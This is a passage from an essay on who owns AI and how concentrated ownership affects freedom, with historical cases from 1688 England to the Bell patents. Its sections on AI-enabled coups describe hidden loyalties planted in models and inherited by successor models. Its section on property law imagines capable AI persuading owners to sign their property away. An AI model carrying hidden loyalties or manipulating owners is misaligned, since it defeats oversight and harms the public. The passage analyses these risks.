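On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, that these posed no immediate threat, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards against new attacks. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on a podcast, saying that the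 government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

This is weaker evidence of coercion than the June order, because the labs reported the weaknesses themselves and a careful owner might well stop such work without being asked. Still, three competitors halted the same research at one agency's request, without a statute or court order, and the public did not know for about two months. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

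### A few large owners or many small ones

The NSA had only three companies to ask, whereas strong encryption software was already in many hands when the government tried to restrict it in the 1990s. The attempt failed partly for that reason. The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Officials investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case, by which time the program could no longer be recalled.

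Many owners who are each unlikely to resist the state can protect a critic better than a few who are more likely to, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a government presses every lab to refuse service to one critic, and each lab decides independently whether to comply. If there are three labs, each with a 20% chance of holding out, the chance that at least one still serves her is 49%. If there are 100 small labs, each with a 5% chance, it is 99%.

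But when the government wants something built, having more labs helps it, by the same arithmetic that applied to the misuse of open weights. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of refusing to make a surveillance system, the government has a 27% chance of finding a willing supplier among three labs and a near certainty among 100. The Pentagon needed only one willing lab, and OpenAI announced its contract within a day of Anthropic's designation.

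Both calculations assume that owners decide separately. A hundred small labs renting from the same few cloud companies would give the critic much less protection, because the government could put its demands to those companies instead. The calculations also leave out that large owners can afford to fight in court. Anthropic ran two lawsuits at once, and 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers supported it in Washington. A ten-person start-up would probably have accepted the government's terms, and no court would have ruled on whether the government may punish a company for its views.

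### When firms and the state grow together

Some critics doubt that the owners want to be independent. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, published an interview with its co-director Sarah West. In the introduction, the interviewer writes that the government and the biggest AI firms have made exclusive procurement and land deals that keep power among a few players, and that OpenAI, Oracle and Meta want "long-term marriages" with the Trump administration. On this account, the government and these firms are fusing, and the industry's libertarian talk hides how much it needs the state.

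The introduction offers little measurement, and a contract does not merge a company with the state, but other facts support its argument. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, paying with grants it had already promised. The June settlement gave officials an early look at Anthropic's models. Eucken warned of such ties between concentrated firms and the state.

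Ball complains that the state bullies companies, while AI Now complains that companies court the state. Both describe a loss of independence, and each problem can lead to the other. A firm that relies on federal land, permits and contracts has more to lose when an official makes a demand.

Full nationalisation would make the state the owner, leaving no private owner to hold out. Hegseth had threatened in February to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw his conduct as the start of a "partial nationalization". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some kind of government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. Outright seizure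 is legally difficult. In 1952, the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War.

The government could gain much of the control over AI models without seizing them, by testing them before release, deciding which foreigners may use them and seeing important findings first. The companies would still be privately owned, and their shareholders would keep the profits and bear the losses.

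### An owner strong enough to threaten the state

Hayek and Friedman worried mainly about governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power. It starts from the premise that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the government, and many coups have failed because too few people obeyed. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their consent.

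"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. In the first, leaders openly replace people with AI systems loyal to the leaders instead of to the law. In the second, someone hides a loyalty to himself inside a model, which behaves normally until it can help him. Models that build their successors could pass the loyalty on. In the third, a small group has exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning, and uses it before others catch up.

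How dangerous each mechanism is depends on who owns the models:

| Mechanism | Private owner | State as owner | Private owner, with the state as reviewer and customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | The head of a company can command its AI but has no army | One leader commands both the AI and the army | The state can demand obedient models, and the company can refuse |
| Hidden loyalty | A few insiders could plant one in models that the army buys | Officials could plant one, and secrecy would hide it from outsiders | Each side can inspect the other's work, given access and skilled staff |
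| Exclusive access | The leading lab's unreleased models, with rivals close behind | The state project, with no domestic rival | The company and a few officials, ahead of everyone else |

State ownership looks worst for the first mechanism, because it combines the two things a dictator needs. Private ownership looks worst for the second, because one company's software could run in many parts of an army while the state had little idea of what the company's engineers had put in it. The 2018 act is meant to guard against this kind of sabotage, so it is reasonable for the government to want to know what is inside the models it buys.

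Competition between AI developers offers protection as long as the leaders stay close together, because rivals a few months behind can warn the public and build defences. That protection weakens if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic continues, since a lead of a few months would then mean a larger gap in ability. A single national project would have only foreign rivals.

Mixed ownership is the safest of the three if the company and the state check each other. It is perhaps the most dangerous if they work together, because they would then have the AI, the army and the means to keep their actions secret. AI Now's complaint is therefore relevant to this danger as well as to competition policy.

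The first mechanism is also a reason to want models that refuse some orders from their own government. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a model that refused only unlawful orders would have met the Pentagon's terms. But someone has to judge, often within minutes, whether an order is lawful. Ball understood the administration's position to be that it would decide this for itself until a court stopped it, which may take months.

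## What protects people who own none of it

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had millions of other customers. Most people own no AI company, chips or valuable weights. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argues that they are protected because they can take their work or money to another owner who offers better terms. Two American writers had attacked this view about twenty years earlier.

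### The owner's right to refuse

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) argues that property law forbids a non-owner to touch the owner's goods even peacefully, and lets the owner lift the ban for anyone who does what he wants. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners.

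Hale imagined a worker with no money. No law forbids him to eat, but every loaf belongs to somebody else, and the law forbids him to eat other people's bread. He can't grow food because every field has an owner, and he can't make goods to sell without somebody else's machines. Hale concluded that the law of property "coerces people into working for factory owners".

He did not use "coercion" as a term of blame. Workers also coerce their employer by threatening to quit, and customers do so by keeping their cash. Without such threats, an employer would still feed his workers to keep them fit to work, as he does his horses. Anything they get beyond that comes from his generosity or his fear that they will leave. On this account, a person's income depends on how much damage he could do by withdrawing.

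Morris Cohen's *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) argues that owning things also gives the owner power over people. Roman lawyers had separated the two, calling an individual's rule over things *dominium* and a prince's rule over people *imperium*. But if my neighbour needs something to live and the law says it is mine, he has to do what I want to get it. Cohen thought the power of financiers was most obvious when a needy country had to borrow foreign capital.

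Cohen said people need some form of government, and he counted property as one, so he did not argue for abolishing it. He wanted lawmakers to judge it by the standards they would apply to any other form of government. On this view, an AI company that decides which hospitals may use its best model is governing those hospitals a little.

### Refusing to trade

Libertarians answer that refusing to trade is different from using force. Mises Daily criticizes Hayek for stretching "coercion" to cover nagging, although a nagged spouse is free to leave. The distinction matters because a company that closes a customer's account has refused to trade but has not used force.

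Hale's definition also covers too much. If withholding something that another person wants is coercion, then a woman who turns down a marriage proposal coerces her suitor. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a post in a libertarian newsletter, points out that progressive legal scholars and anti-market conservatives both now quote Hale against capitalism. Anyone who uses "coercion" as broadly as he did needs another way to tell serious refusals from trivial ones, such as how important the thing refused is and how many other places offer it.

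Cohen has critics too. In *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, Merrill accepts that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government, but denies that more of one has to mean less of the other. Owners, for example, need a good deal of help from the state against strangers. *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference* agrees that owners and sovereigns both tell people what to do, but warns against treating one as a version of the other, because they have authority over different matters. A modern landlord can evict a tenant but can't choose her husband, which Cohen noted a feudal baron could do for his ward.

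The liberal's better answer is that with enough rival owners, one owner's refusal does little harm. Hale had already partly conceded this. He wrote that an employer's threat is effective in proportion to how hard it is to find another job. A peanut seller can't charge more than the buyer would pay to avoid going without or going to another stall.

But independence among owners protects only people who have something the owners want. Hale added that the owners will very likely all refuse a man who has no money. They don't have to conspire to do this. The schoolteacher's chance of finding no house among ten independent landlords was one in 1,024 only if she could pay the rent. If she loses her job, all ten will turn her away for the same reason.

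### What it takes to leave

To exit, a person therefore needs an alternative about as good as what she is leaving, the ability to bear the expense and disruption of moving, and something to offer the next owner.

To illustrate the first two with invented figures, suppose a translation agency gets $100,000 a year of value from the best AI model and $80,000 from the next best, at the same price. Without any AI, it would get $30,000. Switching suppliers would cost $15,000 in staff time.

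| The agency's situation | Most its supplier can demand in the first year |
|---|---|
| The rival model is equally good and moving is free | Nothing |
| The rival model is worth $20,000 less | $20,000 |
| The rival model is worth $20,000 less and moving costs $15,000 | $35,000 |
| No other supplier will serve the agency | $70,000 |

The supplier could demand a higher price. It could also impose a condition, such as requiring the buyer to drop a client the supplier dislikes, and then it has power in the strict sense.

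For everyday work, AI customers are usually somewhere in the first three rows, because several labs compete and the best open models trail the closed ones by months. The most capable models are different because labs don't offer them to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, for example, has far fewer users than Fable 5, and when it came back in June it went first to approved American organisations.

Labs have a good reason to keep such lists, since a model that finds flaws in software can also help attackers. But the same reason applies to every lab with a similar model. If Anthropic turns away a small security firm, OpenAI and Google may do the same, each after its own honest assessment. The firm would then be in the last row of the table for that kind of work, while any larger competitors on the lists would not.

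### Britain as a customer

The British government began assessing what the country's consumers and businesses would lose without models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because of the American order in June 2026, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. It worried that even short delays could hurt productivity and leave companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could take key technologies away from researchers, Times Higher Education reported in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

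The United States also asked its labs to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. By October the White House had reversed its decision to block British officials from this testing, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites The Telegraph. A month later, *Locked in*, a report by the think tank IPPR, still called it "a realistic possibility" that critical systems would be cut off.

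Britain buys from several American AI labs, which gives them strong commercial reasons to keep serving it. That offers little protection if the US government can order all of them to stop, because Britain then effectively has a single supplier.

One remedy is to build an alternative. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain cannot rely on its allies and must fix start-up funding and build more of the technology itself. The government points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund. Together they equal roughly a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

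IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint in the supply chain alone, even with ambitious reform. It recommends pooling capabilities with other middle powers until together they become indispensable. This applies the third part of exit to a country, which is safer if the other side needs something from it. The Netherlands already has some leverage of this kind, because every maker of advanced chips needs ASML's machines.

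An individual can't assemble a coalition of middle powers. What most people have to offer is their work.

### When owners stop needing workers

The propertyless member of a religious minority in Hayek's example depends on somebody wanting to employ him. Hayek thought it no insult for one firm to tell a worker that it doesn't need him, but admitted that in long periods of mass unemployment the effect on many people may be very similar to rejection by a planning authority. He believed there were better ways to prevent unemployment than central planning, but did not pursue the problem further.

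Suppose a bookkeeper's hour is worth $50 to an employer, and competition among employers has pushed her wage close to that. Then an AI system learns to do an hour of her work for $3 of chip time. No employer will pay her much more than $3 an hour, however many employers there are, because all of them can buy the same system. Hale would have predicted this, since her pay depends on what an employer loses when she walks out. Hayek thought that having many owners protected workers like her, but that protection also depended on their labour being scarce.

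*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money needs little from its citizens and often spends little on them. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace workers would give companies and governments a similar incentive to invest in AI and neglect people. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior staff.

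*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from work to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these serve human interests fairly well partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over those roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. Drift in one could also speed up drift in the others, for instance when companies that have grown rich on AI lobby for laws that suit them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts such dangers in a separate class because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

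Carvalho writes that Western countries built their welfare states partly because the social upheaval of industrialisation had made governments afraid of socialist revolution. If AI and robots did the work and supplied the military power, he argues, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

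Carvalho also argues that more competition would solve only part of the problem. Cheap AI from many suppliers would reduce the danger from a few dominant companies, but AI could weaken workers even if the companies selling it had no protection from competitors. The bookkeeper would be no better protected by a thousand rival owners who don't need her labour than by one. He also expects the power to withdraw to pass from workers to AI companies. A company that supplied a country's critical software could do the equivalent of calling a national strike by refusing to serve it.

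### Remaining work, votes and customers

None of these writers has measured the end state, because it has not happened. Their argument depends on a series of steps, some stronger than others.

The first is that AI will do nearly all work for less than a person can live on. There are early signs of this, such as the start-ups that cut junior staff after ChatGPT's release, but they are far from showing that AI will do nearly all work. One economic objection is that chips are scarce. If the chip time needed for a bookkeeping job would earn $30 in drug research, employers will still pay a bookkeeper up to $30 to do the job and free the chips. Some work should therefore remain for people, but it may not pay a living wage, since the $30 falls as chips become plentiful. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to three million by 1960, even though many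 of the animals could still have pulled a plough.

Other work may last because people want a human to do it, or because the law requires one. Carvalho stresses that the current wave of AI automates thinking before manual labour, so plumbers and nurses could keep their bargaining power after accountants have lost theirs. He adds that people who expect AI to outdo them may stop learning skills, and would then have less to offer even in jobs where they could have competed.

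Income tax on individuals and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax companies and capital instead. Drago and Laine fear that it would then neglect its citizens, as some oil states do, but the evidence from oil is disputed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and found a harmful effect, but only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger is greatest when the state collects the money directly, which is a reason to be careful about nationalising AI.

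Votes are the best reason to doubt the chain. Pensioners have no labour to withhold, yet poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to Social Security. In Cohen's example, people without estates outvoted the landed class in 1910, when a British government passed a budget that taxed land despite landowners' fierce opposition. He thinks this ended the effective power of the House of Lords.

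But both cases come from societies that needed their workers. Pensioners had paid into the system, and their children were still working and expected to retire too. Many voters in 1910 were coal miners and railway workers. No democracy has yet had almost everyone in the pensioners' position, so nobody knows how long a majority would keep the power to tax owners who did not need its work. I expect majorities in established democracies would keep it for longer than Carvalho's scenario implies, but that is a guess.

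Consumer power protects people only while they have money to spend. People who have lost their wages can get money only from what they own or from the state. If they have neither source, companies could still sell to one another and to the rich, so the need for buyers may not stop companies from impoverishing the public.

People can lose power even if only part of this chain holds. A union whose members AI can partly replace already has a weaker strike threat, and its members may notice this at the next pay round, long before anyone knows the final outcome.

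### Living on shares

If wages no longer give people something to offer, income from capital might. Someone who receives dividends can pay any landlord or AI company, and so can leave one for another, much as Hayek described.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's warning that the wealthy would keep pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so adding machines lowered the return on each and raised wages. If AI and robots can fully replace workers, that limit on inequality disappears. Nearly all income would go to capital, and people's incomes would depend on how much of it they had owned and saved.

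Small holdings would then do little for most people. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's wealth and receive about 13% of its pre-tax income, mainly from work. Suppose all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return. Their share of income would fall from 13% to 2.5%, and the economy would have to grow more than fivefold to restore their current income. This rough estimate is optimistic, because much of their wealth is in houses and cars, which would earn less than shares in an AI company. Billions of people elsewhere own even less, and poor countries would lose the advantage of low wages, which has helped others attract investment.

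Rapid growth might still make everyone richer. An economy ten times as large would roughly double the poorer half's income, despite their tiny share. So small shareholdings could relieve poverty, but they would not bring much power. A person with twenty shares in Alphabet has no real say while its founders hold most of the votes. A dividend gives her something to offer, but she still needs good alternatives and an affordable way to reach them. How to spread shares more widely is a separate design question, and Trammell and Patel favour heavy, internationally coordinated taxes on capital.

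### Whether property law would last

A share is a claim that courts enforce, and courts depend on people to carry out their orders. If AI systems became much more capable than any human, it isn't obvious why they would keep respecting share ownership.

Optimists answer that AI systems would start out in a world where people own the computers, factories and money. An AI that obeyed human laws could lease what it needed, while one that defied them would have to build everything itself, so law-abiding AIs should win out as long as the rules were not too burdensome. American law written in the 1780s still governs Apple, a company its authors could not have imagined. Workers also pay taxes to support retired strangers, and most do so because breaking the law or moving abroad would leave them worse off.

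Sceptics argue that a rich society usually loses its wealth when it meets a much stronger one, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish. A far more capable AI might not even need to break the law, since it could persuade owners to sign their property away in valid contracts. Even if AI systems found it useful to respect one another's property, as states respect one another's borders, they could do so without respecting people's property.

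The optimists' case depends on people having something that AI systems need, so, like the bookkeeper's position, it is strong while humans hold nearly all the equipment and weakens as AI systems build more of their own. Developers could train models to respect property even when doing so doesn't benefit the models, but much would then depend on how well that training held up. Even an AI that cared about human interests might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it became powerful.

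Small owners could lose out much earlier, and to other people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, some 700 employees threatened to leave, and this led to his return even though the company's documents put the board in charge. If AI systems did those employees' work, whoever the systems obeyed could ignore a board, and perhaps a court, with much less to fear. The other shareholders would still legally own their shares, but they would need somebody willing and able to enforce their rights.

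## What earlier property regimes show

Owners had trouble enforcing their claims long before AI. In seventeenth-century England, kings sometimes forced rich men to lend them money and repaid it late. The struggle between these men and the Crown is one of six historical cases that each test a premise of the liberal argument.

| Case | What people or companies owned | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
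| England after 1688 | Land and government debt | Holders are independent of the state |
| Enclosure of English villages, 1750–1830 | Fields and commons | Title gives control |
| Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea after 1945 | Small farms | Holders are many |
| US railways, 1869 to the early 1900s | Track and trains | Holders act independently of one another |
| The Bell System, 1956 | Patents and the telephone network | Non-owners can turn to another owner |
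| Mainframes and personal computers | Computing hardware | Competition keeps holders many |

Economists have compared enclosed villages with unenclosed ones, and Bell's patents with similar patents held by other companies. The evidence on the other four cases is mostly narrative and before-and-after figures, which cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other changes at the time.

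### English landowners after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and paid nothing until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces this behaviour to the Crown's chronic lack of money. In 1617 it spent £486,000 and took in £450,000. It often covered such gaps by selling land, which lowered its income in later years.

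Individual landowners could do little about this. Gregory King estimated that England had about 16,600 families of lords, knights and gentlemen in 1688, a little over 1% of all families. Most members of Parliament came from this group. In the Glorious Revolution of that year, James II lost his throne, and Parliament gave it to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise taxes, it could check how the Crown spent them, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why William kept to the bargain. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings and could threaten a third, and it voted William enough money for a major war against France.

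Their main evidence comes from lending. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and this time the lenders were willing. When the government founded the Bank of England in 1694 to raise a new loan, investors subscribed a third of it on the first day and all of it within two weeks.

Many historians doubt that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 changed so much. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) describes some who find no sharp change in interest rates or in the protection of property, and others who think the important reforms came gradually from the Civil War onwards. *Design and evolution in institutional development* (Murrell 2016) treats the reforms of 1688 to 1701 as one part of a long evolution across society. The rich had held their land fairly securely for centuries. William's war also gave him a reason to borrow far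 more than his predecessors, regardless of any constitutional change.

Cox himself thinks that the Revolution mattered, but more for Parliament's rights than for private property. Parliament began to grant most taxes for months or a few years, where it had granted James II most of his revenue for life. To measure the change, Cox calls the revenue that Parliament could end *T*, the number of years until it could do so *n*, the king's permanent revenue *P* and the discount rate *r*. The share of the king's income at risk is then

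T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T).

William III had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that threat was worth £2.0 million, or 69% of his income, compared with 7% for James II. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.5 million a year between 1665 and 1685, tripled by 1700. Cox attributes the increase to Parliament being more willing to vote money when it could soon withhold it.

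This supports Friedman's view that private wealth can check a ruler, but the landowners did it together, through Parliament, rather than by each refusing alone. Hayek wanted owners to act separately. But owners who never combine may be too weak to stop a government, and those who can combine against a government can also combine against their customers.

It also helped the landowners that Charles I had no standing army. North and Weingast think the earlier revolt against him would probably have failed if he had had one, as the kings of France and Spain did. A government with AI soldiers would not have that weakness.

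### The enclosure of English villages

Fewer than one person in ten could vote in England during the enclosures, so the Parliament that protected landowners from the king did not represent people with little or no land. *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, a survey of the evidence, concludes that parliaments of wealth holders have not always been good for growth. Enclosure probably did help growth, though small farmers and labourers bore much of the burden.

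According to a Hoover Institution essay, more than a third of English parishes in 1750 had land that was not private property in the modern sense. A farmer owned strips scattered over several large open fields, and villagers shared rights to graze animals, gather wood and cut turf for fuel. Villagers farmed the fields under common rules, so a farmer who wanted to try a new crop needed his neighbours' cooperation. An act of Parliament could replace this system with compact private farms if the owners of roughly three quarters of the land by value agreed, which meant a few large owners could overrule many small ones.

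Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, measured the effects of enclosure in 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by act of Parliament. Comparing the two groups directly would mislead, because parishes chose whether to apply, and those with the most to gain were more likely to do so. To avoid this problem, the economists used the fact that a committee, usually of local members of Parliament, checked each bill against detailed rules. For each parish, they calculated the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes that would probably have faced a similar committee. That rate affected a parish's chance of enclosing but should have been unrelated to the quality of its soil.

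By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also made landholding much more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. The coefficient is 0 when all holdings are equal and approaches 1 when one holder has everything.

The 45% estimate applies to villages whose decision depended on the committee. Many other villages had already fenced much of their land and had less to gain. Averaged over all parishes, the estimated effect is 10% or 11%. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain, with earlier estimates ranging from Robert Allen's 1.9% to the 50% claimed by Arthur Young, who toured English farms at the time.

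The expense of enclosing helps to explain the inequality. Lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences cost at least £12 an acre, so a farmer with 20 acres had to pay £240, almost five times his annual income, and some farmers probably had to sell. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish afterwards. Most historians now think the commissioners who divided the land were scrupulous, though Karl Marx called enclosure robbery. Cottagers could lose their cows even when the division was scrupulous.

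Enclosure supports the premise that title gives control, since owners with compact farms could plant what they liked. But the law had replaced many people's loose claims with firm title for a smaller group. A cottager who could feed a cow and heat her house from the common was better able to refuse a bad wage. Losing the common brought her closer to the position of Hale's penniless worker. Heldring and colleagues find that more people left enclosed parishes, and that those who left were more likely to move to industrial areas, mostly because those areas were nearby.

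Training data may be going through something similar as publishers block AI companies or charge them. Clearer ownership of text would let authors sell it, but would also favour developers that can afford the licences.

### Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

After the Second World War, three East Asian governments used the law to turn tenants into owners. In Japan, under American occupation, the state bought all absentee landlords' farmland, along with most of the rented land that resident landlords held beyond about one hectare each, and sold it to the tenants. It fixed the price while inflation was soaring, so landlords received very little in real terms. Tenants farmed about 46% of the land before the reform and about 10% after it.

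South Korea capped landholdings at about three hectares, and the share of its farmland worked by tenants fell from roughly two thirds in 1945 to under a tenth in the early 1950s. Taiwan first cut rents and then, in 1953, made landlords sell most rented land above about three hectares. It paid them partly in bonds tied to crop prices and partly in shares in state companies.

The rulers who redistributed land owed the landlords little. Americans governed Japan, and Taiwan's Nationalist government had just fled there from mainland China. South Korea's assembly acted after the communist North had given land to its peasants. A government that depended on landlords for money or votes would have found redistribution much harder.

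Harrington's theory that power follows the balance of property in land would predict commonwealths in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea after their land reforms. Japan did become a stable democracy, but the occupiers also gave it a new constitution, so nobody can say how much land reform contributed. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987, and South Korea had mostly authoritarian governments until the same year. By then both were industrial societies in which most people no longer farmed.

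Political scientists disagree about the longer-term effect of land reform. Jong-sung You (2015) compared South Korea and Taiwan with the Philippines, where landed families kept their estates and continued to dominate politics. He argues that land reform made it harder for a rich elite to capture the state. Michael Albertus (2015) found that dictatorships have redistributed more land than democracies, often to destroy a rival elite. Both could be right, since a dictator who destroys the landlords' power may leave behind a society that is easier to govern democratically.

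Taiwan's farmers owned their land but still depended on the state. The government controlled the supply of chemical fertiliser and, until 1973, made farmers pay for it in rice at a rate that favoured the government. A farmer without fertiliser could expect a much smaller harvest, so hundreds of thousands of independent owners had to deal with one supplier. Their position was like that of the ten landlords who owed money to one banker. Companies that each owned a copy of Moonshot's K3 but rented chips from one cloud would be in a similar position.

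The evidence on the economic effects of land reform is clearer than the evidence on its political effects, though still mixed. Heldring and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as places where farm productivity rose before industry grew. Studies of land reform elsewhere find that some reforms raised output and others lowered it by breaking up large farms that had been more efficient. Three countries are too few to isolate the political effects of wide ownership, especially since all three received American aid, one of them during a devastating war.

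### American railways

A railway company spends most of its money before the first train runs. Suppose carrying a ton of wheat between two cities costs $1 in fuel and wages, and the company needs another $1 to pay the interest on the bonds that financed the track. If two companies serve the route, each gains by accepting any price above $1, so competition pushes the price down until neither can pay its bondholders. One goes bankrupt, but its track is still there. A new owner who buys it for half what it cost needs only $1.50 a ton, while the surviving company still needs $2. The two are likely to eventually agree on prices or merge.

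The US rail industry went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP (Fortune, 2026). After the busts, bankers reorganised the bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. J. P. Morgan's syndicate put together the Southern Railway, while Edward Harriman controlled the Union Pacific and Southern Pacific.

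There were still many railway companies, and thousands of investors held their shares. But seven groups made the main decisions, so most of the companies did not act independently. In 1904 the Supreme Court undid one further consolidation by dissolving a holding company through which Morgan, Harriman and James J. Hill had combined the main lines of the northwest.

The railways also had political power. The historian Richard White told the journalist Derek Thompson that they created modern lobbying by trading favours with politicians and bankers whom they called friends. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that concentrating power in the AI hyperscalers could bring back the tainted democracy of that period.

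Shippers needed protection too. Some railways gave secret rebates to Standard Oil, so its competitors paid more for the same journey. A common carrier must serve everybody on the same published terms, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed duties of this kind on the railways. But Kshirsagar notes that the rules had little effect for nearly two decades, and by then the industry had consolidated.

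In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. His comparison fits the industry's finances. Fortune notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of the AI boom out of their own profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably run short of money first, and the other four could afford to buy what was left.

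Large companies might not need a formal takeover to absorb a smaller rival, as Microsoft showed when it hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. Unlike a bankrupt railway's track, however, a lab's best researchers can leave and start another lab.

Kshirsagar worries that cloud companies could capture wealth from their customers in ways that railway owners could not. Railway owners never captured most of the wealth that railways created, which he attributes to three limits. They charged by weight and distance regardless of what a farmer earned from his wheat, they could not see which farms were doing best, and they could not easily become farmers themselves. He argues that cloud companies face none of these limits, since nobody caps their prices, they can see which customers' applications are growing, and they already sell competing software.

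Kshirsagar's point about competing software is the strongest. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, May 2026) makes a similar case that control of infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or oligopolists build the applications. His point about prices is weaker, because a price per token resembles a price per ton. A law firm and a student can pay the same rate for a model even though the firm earns far more from the answers. Kshirsagar also describes each lab as subordinate to one cloud company, which is out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from several.

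### The Bell patents

In 1956 the US telephone industry was close to a complete monopoly. American Telephone & Telegraph and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. The company's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor.

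The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell and split it into three competing companies. The Defense Department lobbied for Bell because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. The settlement, a consent decree, left the company whole, but Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Seventy years after protecting a monopoly that had served it well, the Defense Department tried to punish Anthropic for resisting its terms.

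Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to study what happens when a dominant company has to share its technology. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents belonging to others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if the licence is free, so later citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed from it.

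Through 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents about equally often. They began citing Bell's patents more often in 1955, when companies had reason to expect a settlement along these lines. The gap closed around 1960, the average year in which the Bell patents in the sample expired. Over the first five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies.

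But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Other manufacturers could now use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A manufacturer who could build a better telephone therefore had hardly anyone to sell it to. The version published in 2020 also finds a lasting gain only outside telecommunications.

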